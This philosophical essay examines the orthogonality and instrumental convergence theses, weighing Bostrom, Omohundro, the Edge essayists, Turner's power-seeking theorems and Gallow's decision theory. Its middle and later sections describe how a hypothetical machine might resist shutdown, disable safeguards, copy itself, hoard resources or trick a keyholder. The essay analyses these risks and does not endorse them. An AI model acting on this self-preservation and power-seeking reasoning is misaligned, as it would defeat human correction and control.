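Bostrom (2012) named the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*, two years before the book: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, not wisdom about what is worth wanting. The claim covers agents that could exist, not just those that engineers are likely to build. His full statement includes the words "more or less", which allow for some exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal. A machine that has a strong desire to be stupid, and can rewrite itself, will not stay intelligent for long. A goal must also be connected to whatever makes the machine's decisions, so a sentence about human welfare in a file it never uses is not one of its goals.

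Bostrom drew some support from the philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. If Hume was right, a machine can't acquire a new final goal just by learning more facts. But the thesis could still be true even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, because a machine might have another desire strong enough to override them, or might become very intelligent without forming them.

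Bostrom also discussed a man imagined by the philosopher Derek Parfit. The man cares about his future pain in the normal way unless it will happen on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom didn't need to disagree, because the man could still be superb at planning, such as by scheduling all his operations for Tuesdays.

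People often confuse the orthogonality thesis with the stronger claims that all goals are equally likely and that AI will be hostile. Bostrom warned in a footnote that the thesis leaves open how hard it would be in practice to give a superintelligence a particular goal. He thought a machine that counts the grains of sand on a beach would be easier to build than one with human values, but this required a separate argument about engineering. As for hostility, wanting to hurt people is itself a goal, and the thesis gives no more reason to expect it than to expect kindness.

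A standard example in this literature, similar to the pi machine, is a very capable machine whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It's a useful test for the Edge essays because each contributor's theory of where goals come from implies something about what this machine would do.

### The projection charge

Pinker gave the best-known version of the complaint that people who fear AI are projecting their own traits onto it. In his Edge essay, he defined intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal and called the goals "extraneous to the intelligence itself". He argued that despots and psychopathic killers exist because natural selection shaped "testosterone-sensitive circuits" in one species of primate. He found it telling that people who predicted disaster never imagined AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no wish to dominate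 anyone.

Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, made a similar argument about emotions. He argued that we evolved feelings as shortcuts, so that we get hungry instead of calculating calories, and jealous instead of working out the genetic cost of raising someone else's child. Nobody has designed such feelings into computers, he reasoned, so "it will never occur to them" to act against us. The evolutionary biologist Mark Pagel wrote that self-interest belongs to things that want to stay alive or reproduce, and that people who expect it from a thinking machine confuse "intelligence with aspiration".

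S. Abbas Raza, the founding editor of the website 3 Quarks Daily, considered two ways to build an AI. Programmers could combine many separate skills, in which case they would also choose its values. Or they could copy the brain, including its emotional centres. But those centres evolved to serve a human body, and Raza thought a machine would need its own long process of Darwinian evolution to develop desires that suited its situation. Since it wouldn't get one, people would again choose its values.

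Together, the four essays support an argument with these premises:

1. Human drives for dominance, revenge and survival come from natural selection.
2. Intelligence does not produce such drives by itself.
3. Machines will not evolve these drives, and people will not build them in.
4. A machine would seriously harm people of its own accord only if it had such drives.

If all four are true, machines won't seriously harm people of their own accord.

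Bostrom would have accepted that human drives come from evolution and that intelligence doesn't produce them. He opened his 2012 paper by warning against anthropomorphism, the mistake the skeptics were accusing him of. His example, borrowed from MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, was the old science fiction magazine covers that showed a bug-eyed alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artists had apparently not asked why a giant insect would find her attractive. Bostrom added that an AI could be much less like us than an alien, because the alien would have evolved.

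Pinker's remark about female lines makes the same mistake. Natural selection also produced female psychology, so a machine that lacks a male primate's ambition has no reason to have a female primate's restraint. Females of other species aren't reliably peaceful either. In another Edge essay, the cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman described a mantis whose hungry females attract males with a pheromone and then eat them. Bensinger of MIRI had already answered Pinker's November version of the remark by pointing out that nature is violent because it is inhuman, not because it is male.

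Whether machines lack these drives depends on what people do. Pagel admitted that machines might become self-interested if they had to compete for electricity to survive and could alter their own behaviour. The evolutionary psychologist John Tooby, who complained that we project "primate dominance dramas" onto AIs, thought people could give them strong desires and the power to act, though he called the idea insane. Hoffman expected AIs to reproduce, compete and evolve as more of the world's computers became connected. The skeptics were probably right about the machines of 2015, but they had no guarantee that later machines would also lack these drives.

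The argument wrongly claims that only human-like drives could make a machine dangerous. The paperclip machine did not evolve and feels neither jealousy nor ambition, but it uses steel, land and energy, and its goal gives it no reason to leave any of these for people. By Shermer's own account, feelings are shortcuts that save us from calculating, so a machine that can do the calculation doesn't need them. If it works out that somebody is reducing its output of paperclips, it may act against that person without the feeling of being cheated that can lead people to take revenge.

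Pagel cited the "unspeakable things" that some viruses do "to humans" as evidence that such behaviour has nothing to do with intelligence, but it has nothing to do with emotion either. He might answer that natural selection made viruses good at reproducing, and that this is what he means by self-interest. In that case self-interest is only a tendency to produce a certain result, and the paperclip machine has such a tendency too.

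Pinker acknowledged the worry that a machine might cause harm without malice, by being so clever at pursuing one goal, such as commandeering energy, that it would "run roughshod" over human safety. He replied that progress would be slow, which is an argument about speed rather than psychology. Shermer also expected small steps, citing his new 2014 Ford Flex, which looked almost identical to the 2010 model it replaced but had dozens of tiny improvements.

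Raza instead thought that designers could easily prevent an AI from changing its basic instructions. That would help if the instructions were right, but it would make a mistake like the paperclip machine's permanent.

### The same premise as a reason for concern

In his Edge essay, Yudkowsky started from the same separation of intelligence and goals, and thought a superintelligence could not work out good goals for itself. He relied on Hume again, this time on the gap between statements about what is and what ought to be. In Yudkowsky's modern version, an agent's utility function, which ranks outcomes, contains information that isn't in the agent's picture of the world.

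He compared two possible futures a hundred million years from now. In one, a civilisation of strange and varied minds fills the galaxy, most of them happy most of the time. In the other, most of the available matter has become paperclips. If a mind prefers the civilisation, he argued, we can trace that preference to the point where it entered the system and imagine a slightly different mind with the preference reversed.

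More intelligence wouldn't settle the matter. Suppose two machines agree that plan X has a 90% chance of producing the civilisation and a 10% chance of producing the paperclips, and that plan Y has the opposite chances. The first machine values the civilisation at 1 and the paperclips at 0. Plan X is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 to it and plan Y is worth 0.1, so it chooses X. The second machine has the two values reversed and chooses Y. If both machines study physics for another century, they may revise the probabilities, but they will revise them in the same way. Each will still choose whichever plan is more likely to produce the outcome it values.

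Yudkowsky expected that building a machine with the first set of values would be technically difficult. In his example, programmers train a machine on examples of happy, smiling people. At first it makes people smile, and all the tests go well. Once it is clever enough to invent molecular nanotechnology, it covers the universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. The machine could know that nobody had wanted this, but that knowledge wouldn't change its behaviour unless its goal referred to what its makers wanted.

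He also thought that people might have to get this right the first time they build something smarter than themselves. He and Pinker agreed that goals are separate from intelligence, but disagreed about whether anyone could correct the goals later.

The physicist Frank Wilczek, a Nobel laureate, cited Hume's line that reason is the slave of the passions and summarised it for AI as "Incentives, not abstract logic, drive behavior." Military AI alarmed him most. An army will want its machines to be alert to threats and good at fighting them, and if those values go slightly wrong, he wrote, they turn into paranoia and aggression. Raza had also considered robot soldiers, but thought them no more dangerous to humanity than other weapons, because they would only carry out their makers' intentions. Wilczek's view is more plausible, since makers often fail to put their intentions into a machine exactly.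 He also had a good answer to the claim that nobody would build aggressive drives into machines, which was that armies have money, a reason to do it, and rivals who might do it first.

Joscha Bach agreed with Pinker almost word for word. He called intelligence "a toolbox to reach a given goal" and attributed the human desire for power to primate evolution. But he said that the machines would, at least initially, serve the goals of the organisations that used them. A company with a harmful business model would become "truly dangerous". Pinker had discussed human misuse only as the plot of an evil genius, who would have to recruit brilliant conspirators and keep them secret and loyal. The danger Bach described requires neither genius nor secrecy, because it could come from a paperclip company trying to sell more paperclips.

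If the orthogonality thesis is true, intelligence alone would not give a machine the bad goals the skeptics mostly asked about or the good goals Yudkowsky asked about. Bostrom himself drew the conclusion about good goals, writing that we can't assume a superintelligence would have benevolence, humility or even scientific curiosity. Someone who accepts Pinker's premise therefore still needs a reason to think that a machine indifferent to people would leave them alone.

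### Intelligence that brings kindness or ambition

Other contributors denied that goals are independent of intelligence. Dirk Helbing, a computational social scientist at ETH Zurich, believed that thinking machines would eventually follow ethical principles. He thought it might be bad for humans to choose those principles, because people acting in their own interests have not ended crime or war. Left to themselves, he expected, machines would probably learn that it is good to cooperate and that diversity helps innovation.

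The paperclip machine could learn all this and still have making paperclips as its only goal. It would have a reason to cooperate with people while it needed them to run its mines and factories, but that reason would disappear if it could make more paperclips without them. Likewise, knowing that diversity helps innovation gives a reason to protect diversity only to someone who wants innovation. Helbing's optimism therefore depends on the machine already having suitable goals, yet he suggested that people might do better not to supply them. If he was wrong about what machines would learn, following that advice would be very harmful.

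Alexander Wissner-Gross, a scientist and entrepreneur, cited research suggesting that many kinds of intelligent behaviour come from a drive to maximise future freedom of action, meaning the range of futures an agent can still reach. A robot holding a tool, for example, can change its surroundings in more ways than a robot without one. He called destructive acts "highly unintelligent" because they are usually hard to reverse and so reduce this freedom.

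This doesn't follow, because an irreversible act can close off the victim's future while keeping the attacker's open. A machine that kills the only person able to switch it off probably has more futures available afterwards. Wissner-Gross's own example supports this. He said that financial markets, where wealth is a measure of freedom, tend to transfer wealth from less intelligent traders to more intelligent ones. He then proposed licences for advanced AIs and taxes on intelligence, which would make little sense if intelligent machines were bound to be considerate.

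His theory could exclude the paperclip machine by definition, since a machine that uses up everything for paperclips isn't maximising its freedom and so doesn't count as intelligent. But calling it unintelligent would not make it less capable. He also advised designers to consider making machines maximise humanity's freedom instead of their own, and so conceded that the designers choose the goal.

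He also made a stranger argument, which is harder to dismiss. Even a selfish machine might treat humans well, because its kindness would be evidence that any more intelligent beings will be kind to it. The machine's behaviour wouldn't affect how those beings act. It would only give the machine a reason to think that powerful minds tend to be kind, and philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent should act just to get such evidence. Bostrom had described a similar case in a footnote, in which an agent becomes altruistic towards others that it believes reason as it does. It isn't clear that a superintelligence would believe this of humans.

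The computer scientist Daniel Hillis wrote in his Edge essay that thinking machines will be ambitious and "hungry for power—both physical and computational", because it is in the nature of intelligence to grow. He compared them to governments and corporations, which people designed to serve the common good but which then developed goals of their own.

The comparison with corporations is good evidence that designers lose control of what they build. It is poor evidence that ambition comes with intelligence, because corporations consist of people who were ambitious before they joined. The charge of projection therefore applies to Hillis, but hardly at all to Bostrom. Hillis may still have been right about how such machines would behave, because of instrumental convergence, but the paperclip machine would seek more computers to make paperclips, not because intelligence naturally expands. Hillis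 also wanted designers to give machines "the values that make us human", which he called a hard problem, so he can't have thought that intelligence determines all of a machine's goals.

### Whether a machine could reconsider its goal

Later philosophers developed a better objection than any in the collection, starting from the fact that people sometimes think about their goals and change them. Müller and Cannon (2021) argued in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that the case for danger uses "intelligence" in two senses. People who fear that a superintelligence would escape human control imagine general intelligence, like ours but greater. But the claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching a goal that someone else has set.

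The two philosophers thought that neither sense of intelligence supports the whole argument. A person brought up to count grains of sand could come to see the task as pointless, so a machine with greater general intelligence should be able to do so too. A program with only instrumental intelligence might never question its goal, but it might also resemble existing chess and Go programs, which play at a superhuman level and have no information about anything beyond the board. The philosophers asked how such a program would ever start to consider the rest of the world.

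In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2021) replied that the paperclip machine could reflect on its goal and would still keep it. Suppose it compares its goal with that of preserving ecosystems. It needs a standard for the comparison, and its current standard is the number of paperclips. By that standard, it will usually keep its goal, as the pi machine would.

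The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't rise above its narrow goal of making paperclips. Häggström answered that if it did, making paperclips had never been its whole goal. Its real goal would have been something like making paperclips until it found something worthier.

He did allow for exceptions. A stronger machine might, for example, capture the paperclip machine and order it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the paperclip machine refuses, its captor will destroy it and every paperclip the captor can find. If it obeys, its captor will build and maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10^17 paperclips. The paperclip machine will change its goal, because that leads to more paperclips. Bostrom had listed other exceptions in 2012. An agent might adopt the goal of keeping its promises, for instance, so that others would trust it enough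 to make deals.

Müller and Cannon also asked why a superintelligent Go player would think of killing everyone to improve its chances but never think that killing everyone is bad. Häggström answered that the machine could consider that idea. If "bad" means making a loss at Go more likely, the idea is false, and intelligence helps a mind reject false ideas. If "bad" means something else, such as causing more suffering than pleasure, the machine could agree that killing everyone is bad and still have no reason to avoid it.

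This is a good reply for a machine with one clear final goal. But Häggström's answer to Lindenfors is true by definition, so it doesn't show whether real machines will have such a goal. He suggested that people change their aims partly because they don't know what their final goals are, if they have any, and a machine might be in the same position. Müller and Cannon could then be right that it would revise its goals. They would still need a reason to expect the revision to favour human beings, since reflecting on their lives has led some people to pacifism and others to fanaticism.

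Moral realism could provide that reason. It is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone wants, and if it is correct, a superintelligence might discover those truths as it discovers theorems. *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the chance that moral realism is true at about 85%. It also offers a wager that if realism is false, nothing matters, so it wouldn't be bad if everyone died. If the wager has a 50% chance of working, the chance that realism is false and the wager fails is 0.15 × 0.5, or 7.5%.

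The wager concerns whether we should mind dying, so it doesn't help us judge whether a machine would kill us. People who don't believe in moral facts can also still want to live. The argument from realism is better, but it needs two more steps: the machine must discover the moral facts and then be moved to act on them. Even if each of these steps also had an 85% chance given the one before, the chance of all three would be 0.85^3, or about 61%. Bostrom had pointed out that an agent could plan perfectly and still lack whatever faculty it needs to understand moral facts. Häggström thought that moral realism left some questions about the argument unsettled. We also don't know that a machine acting on the moral facts would be good for us. Müller and Cannon mention the possibility that ending the human species is the most ethical course, though they doubt that we should then call it a risk.

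### From possible to likely

The economist Bryan Caplan accepted that AI would not be "automatically nice" but didn't see why this should worry anyone, since no creature is automatically nice. He argued on Econlib (2016) that Yudkowsky needed the stronger premise that AIs have a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice. Caplan found that plausible only because governments would build such machines on purpose, and he was no more afraid of those than of the un-nice governments that already exist. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* similarly objects that people defend the orthogonality thesis as a claim about what is possible and then use it as if it showed what is likely.

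The complaint is justified, and Yudkowsky conceded the general point in a comment under Caplan's post, agreeing that "only probabilities matter". The orthogonality thesis rules out one reason for confidence, the idea that any sufficiently intelligent machine must turn out good. To estimate the probability of disaster, we also need to know how people will build the machines and how well they will control the resulting goals.

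Bostrom described two ways to predict a machine's goals from how people make it. If its designers can give it the goal they intend, we can expect it to pursue that goal. If they copy a human brain, the machine may inherit human motives, though the copying could corrupt them. Raza assumed that the designers would succeed, while Yudkowsky's smiley-face example shows how they might fail without noticing. The philosopher Andy Clark suggested in his Edge essay that machines which learn from human words and pictures would come to think much as we do. If so, some goals might be much more likely than others.

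## Whether machines without human drives would still seek power

Bostrom also used the instrumental convergence thesis to predict part of a machine's behaviour without knowing its final goal or how people built it. Most long projects go better if the person doing them stays alive, keeps caring about the result and has plenty of money. According to the thesis, something similar is true of machines. If so, a machine could resist its operators without any of the drives that Pinker, Shermer and Pagel said it would lack.

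### The chess robot

Steve Omohundro made the argument several years before Bostrom. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he argued that machines with harmless goals will still behave harmfully unless people design them carefully. The paper appeared in a conference volume in February 2008, and he presented it in Memphis that March. An earlier speaker on military robots had suggested that some of the audience might prefer to hear about chess machines, and Omohundro told them that chess machines could be dangerous too.

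His example, in the transcript *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), was a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It has the same reasons as the pi machine to stop people from turning it off or changing its goal, and to seek more computers. It also has reason to rewrite itself, because a better algorithm would improve every later game. Omohundro expected such a robot to break into other machines, copy itself and steal resources, "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

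Omohundro considered two ways to stop a robot from improving itself. Operators could lock it out of its own code, or they could give it a revulsion against changing itself. He thought an intelligent machine would treat either one as a problem to solve, perhaps by building a second program to do what it could not do itself. This is plausible for the lock but less so for the revulsion. A robot that is truly averse to self-modification has no reason to look for a way around the aversion unless its designers defined the aversion too narrowly, which Omohundro in effect assumed they would.

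He called these tendencies "drives", meaning only that they will be present unless something counteracts them. Bostrom thought the word misleading because it suggests that the machine feels an urge, as we feel hunger. People file tax returns to avoid trouble that would get in the way of many other things they want, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to do it. The chess robot would keep itself running for the same sort of reason.

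### Five subgoals and their limits

Bostrom listed five subgoals that he expected many intelligent agents to seek. Three are survival, an unchanged final goal and more resources, which the pi machine also had reasons to seek. The other two are better reasoning and knowledge, because better decisions achieve more, and better technology, because efficient methods get more out of the same materials.

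He attached conditions to the list. Intelligence isn't always worth the resources it uses. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. A machine that arrives after its rivals have taken the available resources may find nothing worth seizing. Software can also copy itself, so a particular copy may care little about its own survival as long as another copy keeps the goal. A machine that doesn't resist when its operators delete it may be harmless, or it may have a copy elsewhere.

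Bostrom also answered the objection that a machine with a modest goal, such as computing the first thousand digits of pi, would soon finish and stop. A machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips could still have miscounted after making them, so it can use extra resources to check repeatedly. If another inspection would raise its confidence from 99.9% to 99.99%, the machine will continue for even that small gain unless another action would serve its goal better.

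This answer assumes that inspections carry no penalty. If success scores 1 and the designers subtract 0.001 for each inspection, another inspection is no longer worthwhile, because it adds only 0.0009 to the chance of success. A machine with a limited goal and a penalty for using resources is therefore much less worrying than one built to make as many paperclips as possible, provided that people set both the goal and the penalty correctly.

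A real machine's preferences might also be too inconsistent to amount to one clear goal. If each trip costs $100, a machine that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will spend $300 to end up where it started. Omohundro expected that a machine able to rewrite itself would notice this waste and remove it. Bostrom was less sure, because although a clever bookmaker can take money from an agent with inconsistent beliefs, an agent that never bets has little to lose from them.

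Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, tested the theory from four directions, one of which was "the messy case of human motivations". People have long had inconsistent preferences without ruining themselves, so Bostrom was probably right that the pressure towards consistency can be weak. But the argument requires only a goal stable enough to plan for, not perfect consistency, and a machine without such a goal would not be very useful.

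### Why the argument needs no human motive

The argument for self-protection has these premises:

1. The machine has a goal that it has not yet achieved.
2. It can predict roughly what will follow from different actions.
3. It chooses the action that it predicts will do the most for the goal.
4. It predicts that it will achieve less if people switch it off, change its goal or take away its resources.
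5. It can make these things less likely, and doing so would help the goal more than anything else it could do instead.

If all five premises are true, the machine will try to stop people from doing these things. A thermostat doesn't resist being turned off because it predicts nothing, so it doesn't meet the second premise. The argument doesn't depend on human drives, since none of its premises involves fear, pride or evolution. Skeptics who make the projection charge may well be right that machines won't have such drives, but to reject the argument they have to reject one of the five premises.

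In his Edge essay, Pinker asked whether an AI would deliberately disable its safeguards, and replied, "Why would it want to?" His own definition of intelligence suggests a reason. If intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal, and a safeguard blocks that goal, then disabling the safeguard is one of the means, even for a machine with no wish to depose its masters.

Pinker also gave "commandeering energy" as an example of a goal that people might program into a machine. But a machine has a reason to seek energy even if its only programmed goal is to play chess or cure malaria, so engineers can't solve the problem by leaving energy out of its goals. They have to add something that stops the machine from taking energy, money, computers and other resources in ways they would object to.

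Pagel wrote that computers "don't mind, much less worry, about being switched off". That was surely true in 2015, but the chess robot could resist being switched off without minding it, because it compares futures by whether they contain chess.

In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reported that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with the argument, while adults in his audiences had stood up, red in the face, and screamed at him. People often called the argument anthropomorphic. Others said that it applied only to evolved or emotional systems, or that it came from an insufficiently "feminine" view of intelligence. He answered that it applies to anything trying to accomplish something, including committees and bacteria.

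The bacteria don't support his argument. They protect themselves without planning, because natural selection removed those that failed to protect themselves. Pagel could fairly reply that computers haven't gone through similar selection. The chess robot is a better example because it arrives at the same behaviour by planning, without having evolved it.

Planning could even lead a machine to take revenge, a behavior Shermer had explained as an evolved shortcut. In the Memphis talk, Omohundro described a case he credited to the researcher Carl Shulman. A machine in a conflict rewrites its own goal so that it values punishing anyone who harms it, even when doing so also harms the machine. It then shows the new goal to its opponents, which gives them a reason to leave it alone. The case is speculative, but it shows how a machine could behave vengefully without vengeful feelings.

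### Omohundro's answer to the Edge question

Omohundro's Edge essay is the fullest statement of the argument in the collection. He began by citing McKinsey's prediction that AI and robotics would create more than $50 trillion of economic value by 2025, and the introduction in 2014 of autonomous missiles, swarm boats and robot submarines. He expected the resulting arms races to push people into deploying systems too soon.

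He then explained that modern AI is based on the "rational agent" of 1940s economics, which always takes the best action for its goal. A procedure for finding that action exists, but it needs too much computation, so real systems approximate it with the resources they have. He argued that approximately rational systems that repeatedly improve themselves tend to develop "rational drives". Most such systems will meet their goals better if they keep people from turning them off, copy themselves, and acquire more computing power and money. He thought they were likely to do these things in harmful ways unless designers built in human ethical values.

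Omohundro still argued that people could control powerful machines. He wrote that the machines must obey the laws of physics and mathematics, and cited the physicist Seth Lloyd's work to argue that the whole universe, running as a quantum computer since the big bang, could not have found a 500-bit cryptographic key. He wanted people to build software infrastructure that they could prove secure, which would allow much firmer limits on resources than Dietterich had in mind.

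Under this plan, a machine could still get past a perfect lock by tricking, paying or threatening the person who holds the key. Omohundro also wanted machines to have human values, as well as legal and economic reasons to behave. He noted that at least 27 species of humans have existed and that only ours is left, which he put down to our finding ways to limit individual drives and cooperate.

### Competition, programming and permission

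Other contributors thought that machines might come to protect themselves without planning to. In their Edge essay, the psychologists Jessica Tracy and Kristin Laurin imagined a kind of natural selection among machines, which they assumed will someday control their own access to electricity and bandwidth and be responsible for their own "life" and "death". The machines that survive will be those with a goal of increasing their own efficiency, much as the genes that last are those that get themselves reproduced. Such machines would compete for limited resources, form alliances and perhaps develop selves, which the psychologists hoped would make them care about us.

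This is close to Pagel's concession about machines that have to compete for electricity, though he added that people would have to start that competition. Tracy and Laurin likewise assumed that machines would somehow get control of their own power supply. On Omohundro's argument, a capable machine would have a reason to seek that control before any competition began, so keeping machines from competing would not be enough to prevent it.

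The physicist Garrett Lisi also expected competition, but he was mostly cheerful about it. He reasoned that the first superintelligent machines will use enormous amounts of electricity, so "they'll need to earn money to survive", and that they will earn it by selling people things they want. He thought machines run by governments would be much more hazardous, because governments make their own laws. Lisi was right that a machine can get resources by trading instead of stealing. But trade is attractive only while it is easier than stealing, and Lisi wrote that the machines would be motivated to serve people "at least for a while". Bostrom gave the same warning about any machine that cooperates only because cooperation serves its goal.

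The security expert Bruce Schneier thought machines would protect themselves only if someone programmed them to. He asked how the law could punish a machine like the program two Swiss artists had made, which spent $100 a week in bitcoin on random items from an online black market. It had bought ten ecstasy tablets and a fake Hungarian passport. Such a machine feels no shame, he argued, and the threat of execution would not affect it without "a self-preservation function".

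Schneier was right that the threat of execution or a fine couldn't influence the shopping program, which chose its purchases at random. But either threat could influence a machine that planned ahead, even if nobody had programmed it to value its life, because it couldn't pursue its goal after an execution and would have less money to spend on the goal after a fine. This makes Schneier's legal problem a little easier, and it makes his security problem harder because the machine would also have a reason to avoid getting caught.

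Aubrey de Grey's fixed list of permitted methods would stop such planning before it starts. Many machines might finish a job faster than one, but his ideal machine, which he called a "minion", will not consider copying itself unless copying is on the list, even though it may "know" that this would be a good idea. De Grey therefore rejects the third premise of the argument above, since the minion does not look for whatever would do the most for its goal.

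This answers Omohundro better than the projection charge does. But a useful list tends to contain broad methods. A machine allowed to write and run programs, for example, might be able to copy itself without using any method called "copying". A list narrow enough to prevent this would also rule out the new solutions that people want intelligent machines to find. De Grey accepted that loss, but he also wrote that people will eventually develop any possible technology that anyone finds desirable, so he can't have expected everyone to build only minions.

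### Four outcomes against one

Omohundro and Bostrom made claims about "most" systems and "almost any" goal without counting any. A small example shows how someone might count them. Suppose a machine can reach any one of four outcomes, A, B, C and D, if it stays on, and only outcome E if someone switches it off. We don't know its goal, so we draw the worth of each outcome independently from the same distribution, say evenly between 0 and 1. One set of draws might be:

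| Outcome | A | B | C | D | E (off) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth to the machine | 0.31 | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

This machine does best by staying on and choosing B. If E had been 0.80, it would do best by letting someone switch it off.

Each of the five outcomes is equally likely to have the highest worth, so E is best in one case out of five and staying on is best in the other four, or 80%. If staying on led to 99 outcomes instead of four, it would be best in 99% of cases. The machine's preference for staying on comes entirely from having more outcomes to choose from, since we gave it no fear of death and no liking for being on.

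The machine must be able to choose, though. If it couldn't plan, and staying on gave it A, B, C or D at random, the average value of those four would exceed E's only half the time.

Resisting may also have drawbacks for the machine. Suppose someone will switch it off unless it resists, and resisting lowers the value of the outcome by an amount *c* on the same scale. The chance that resisting is best is then (1 − *c*) − (1 − *c*^5)/5. This is the same 80% as before when *c* is 0, 60% when *c* is 0.2, and about 31% when *c* is 0.5.

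These figures are not estimates of how likely a real machine is to resist, because people don't draw a machine's goals at random. They can try to make a machine value shutting down on request above everything else, and if they succeed, it will comply. They can also make resistance more likely by giving it a task that takes a hundred years.

An agent may also plan without considering its own shutdown. A program that plans delivery routes compares roads and times. None of the plans it compares include its off switch, so finding better routes would not lead it to protect itself.

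### The power-seeking theorems

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a more general version of this result. They wanted to settle whether the fear of power-seeking machines came only from anthropomorphism, and cited Pinker in connection with that view.

Turner and colleagues used a standard model called a Markov decision process. It consists of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. A reward function gives every state a number, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 determines how much later rewards count. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects the most discounted reward. The researchers kept the environment fixed, varied the reward function and asked which actions were optimal most often.

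They defined the power of a state *s* as the agent's average ability to achieve different goals from there:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

Here R is a reward function, V* is the maximum total discounted reward the agent can collect from *s* under R, and E is the average over many reward functions. The formula subtracts R(*s*) because the agent is already in *s* and can't change that reward. The fraction converts the long-run total into an amount per step. In the five-outcome example, if the agent stays in whichever outcome it picks, being on has a power of 0.8, the average of the highest of four draws, and being off has a power of 0.5.

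The proof relies on symmetry. Suppose one action leads to a part of the environment that contains a copy of everything another action leads to, and more. If a reward function makes the smaller part best, swapping the rewards between matching states produces a reward function that makes the larger part best. Each reward function that favors the smaller part therefore has a matching one that favors the larger part, so the smaller part can never be best for a majority of them. In the five-outcome example, there are 120 ways to assign five different values to the outcomes. The highest value goes to E in 24 of them and to one of the other four outcomes in 96.

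A designer can represent shutdown as a state that the agent can never leave. If the agent optimises its long-run average reward, avoiding that state is optimal for most reward functions, provided there are other states it could stay in. Turner and colleagues illustrated this with Pac-Man. When one direction leads straight to a ghost and "game over", most reward functions favour another direction, even though most of them don't resemble the game's scoring. The same tendency can also lead to behaviour that people would like. A robot in a room with a vase tends not to break it immediately, because it can't unbreak it.

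The theorems make no assumptions about psychology, so the charge of projection doesn't apply to them, but they don't show that real systems will seek power. They apply to optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe, and trained systems are rarely optimal. In the paper's main example, an agent that optimizes only for its next step has no preference for keeping its options open. The researchers also did not prove that such agents would take power away from people, and they wrote that they did not yet formally understand when that would happen.

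"Most" also gives every rearrangement of the rewards equal weight, although designers choose rewards on purpose. The researchers acknowledged this and replied that it may still be hard to specify a reward that gives no incentive for bad power-seeking. That may be true, but it does not follow from the theorems.

Turner's later thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), shows that optimal policies do not seek power by definition. In one of its examples, going north leads to a state with a power of 3/4 but is optimal with probability 1/3, while going northeast leads to a state with a power of 2/3 and is optimal with probability 2/3. This is possible because power is an average over goals, so large gains for a few goals can outweigh small losses for many.

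### Useful to have and rational to pursue

In *Instrumental divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow (2024) used decision theory to study the same question and found the argument less convincing. He wrote a draft of the paper on a fellowship from the Center for AI Safety, an organisation that warns about AI risk. Gallow objected that Bostrom moves too quickly from what would be useful to an agent to what it will pursue. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his aims, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money.

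People had told him that a superintelligence could acquire resources at little cost. He answered that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the costs are low is making an assumption about the agent's desires. This goes a bit too far, because a machine that can take over a data centre in a second instead of a year gives up less of almost anything else it might have done with the time. But he is right that costs belong in the calculation, and in the example above they reduced 80% to 31%.

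Gallow imagined a superintelligent agent whose desires are a random sample of all possible desires. He proved that in any single decision, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either of two given options. If it has *n* options that differ in their consequences, it will choose any particular one with a probability of at least 1/2^(*n*−1), which is 25% for three options and 12.5% for four. He also found that the agent is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance, that give it more choices later, or that preserve its desires. He found no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or greater intelligence.

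The agent's bias towards keeping its desires works much like the five-outcome example. Suppose the agent can keep its desires and then choose between *a* and *b*, or adopt new desires that will make it choose *a*. The possible results are *a* with the old desires, *b* with the old desires, and *a* with the new ones. If the worth of each is drawn independently from the same distribution, keeping the old desires is best in two cases out of three.

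An agent that tends to keep more choices open may still risk its own survival, however. Gallow described a game in which the agent can either end the game safely or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Most of the possible ways to continue require taking the first shot, so an agent with random desires will usually play.

The example works because safety ends the agent's choices. With an off switch, shutdown normally ends them, and in such cases Gallow's own results favour staying on. He could rightly reply that everything depends on the details of the decision. His argument therefore weakens Bostrom's claims about resources and technology more than it weakens Omohundro's claim about being turned off.

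His assumption of random desires is also strange, as he partly admitted. A random desire ranks complete ways the world could go, and hardly any such ranking resembles a task that someone would give a machine. Tasks take time and usually use something up. In one of Gallow's examples, the agent wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, so it has no reason to hoard resources or invent anything, but it still has a reason to avoid being shut down on the way back from the shop. A machine with an open-ended task, such as winning as many chess games as possible, has a much stronger reason to protect itself and a use for more resources.

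Gallow's last point is that "more likely" does not mean "likely". People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but hardly anyone will say either. This is a good reply to Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default outcome of building a superintelligence, because we can't infer how probable a catastrophe is from a bias towards self-protection. Gallow concluded that judging the danger requires studying what desires, if any, future AI systems are likely to have.

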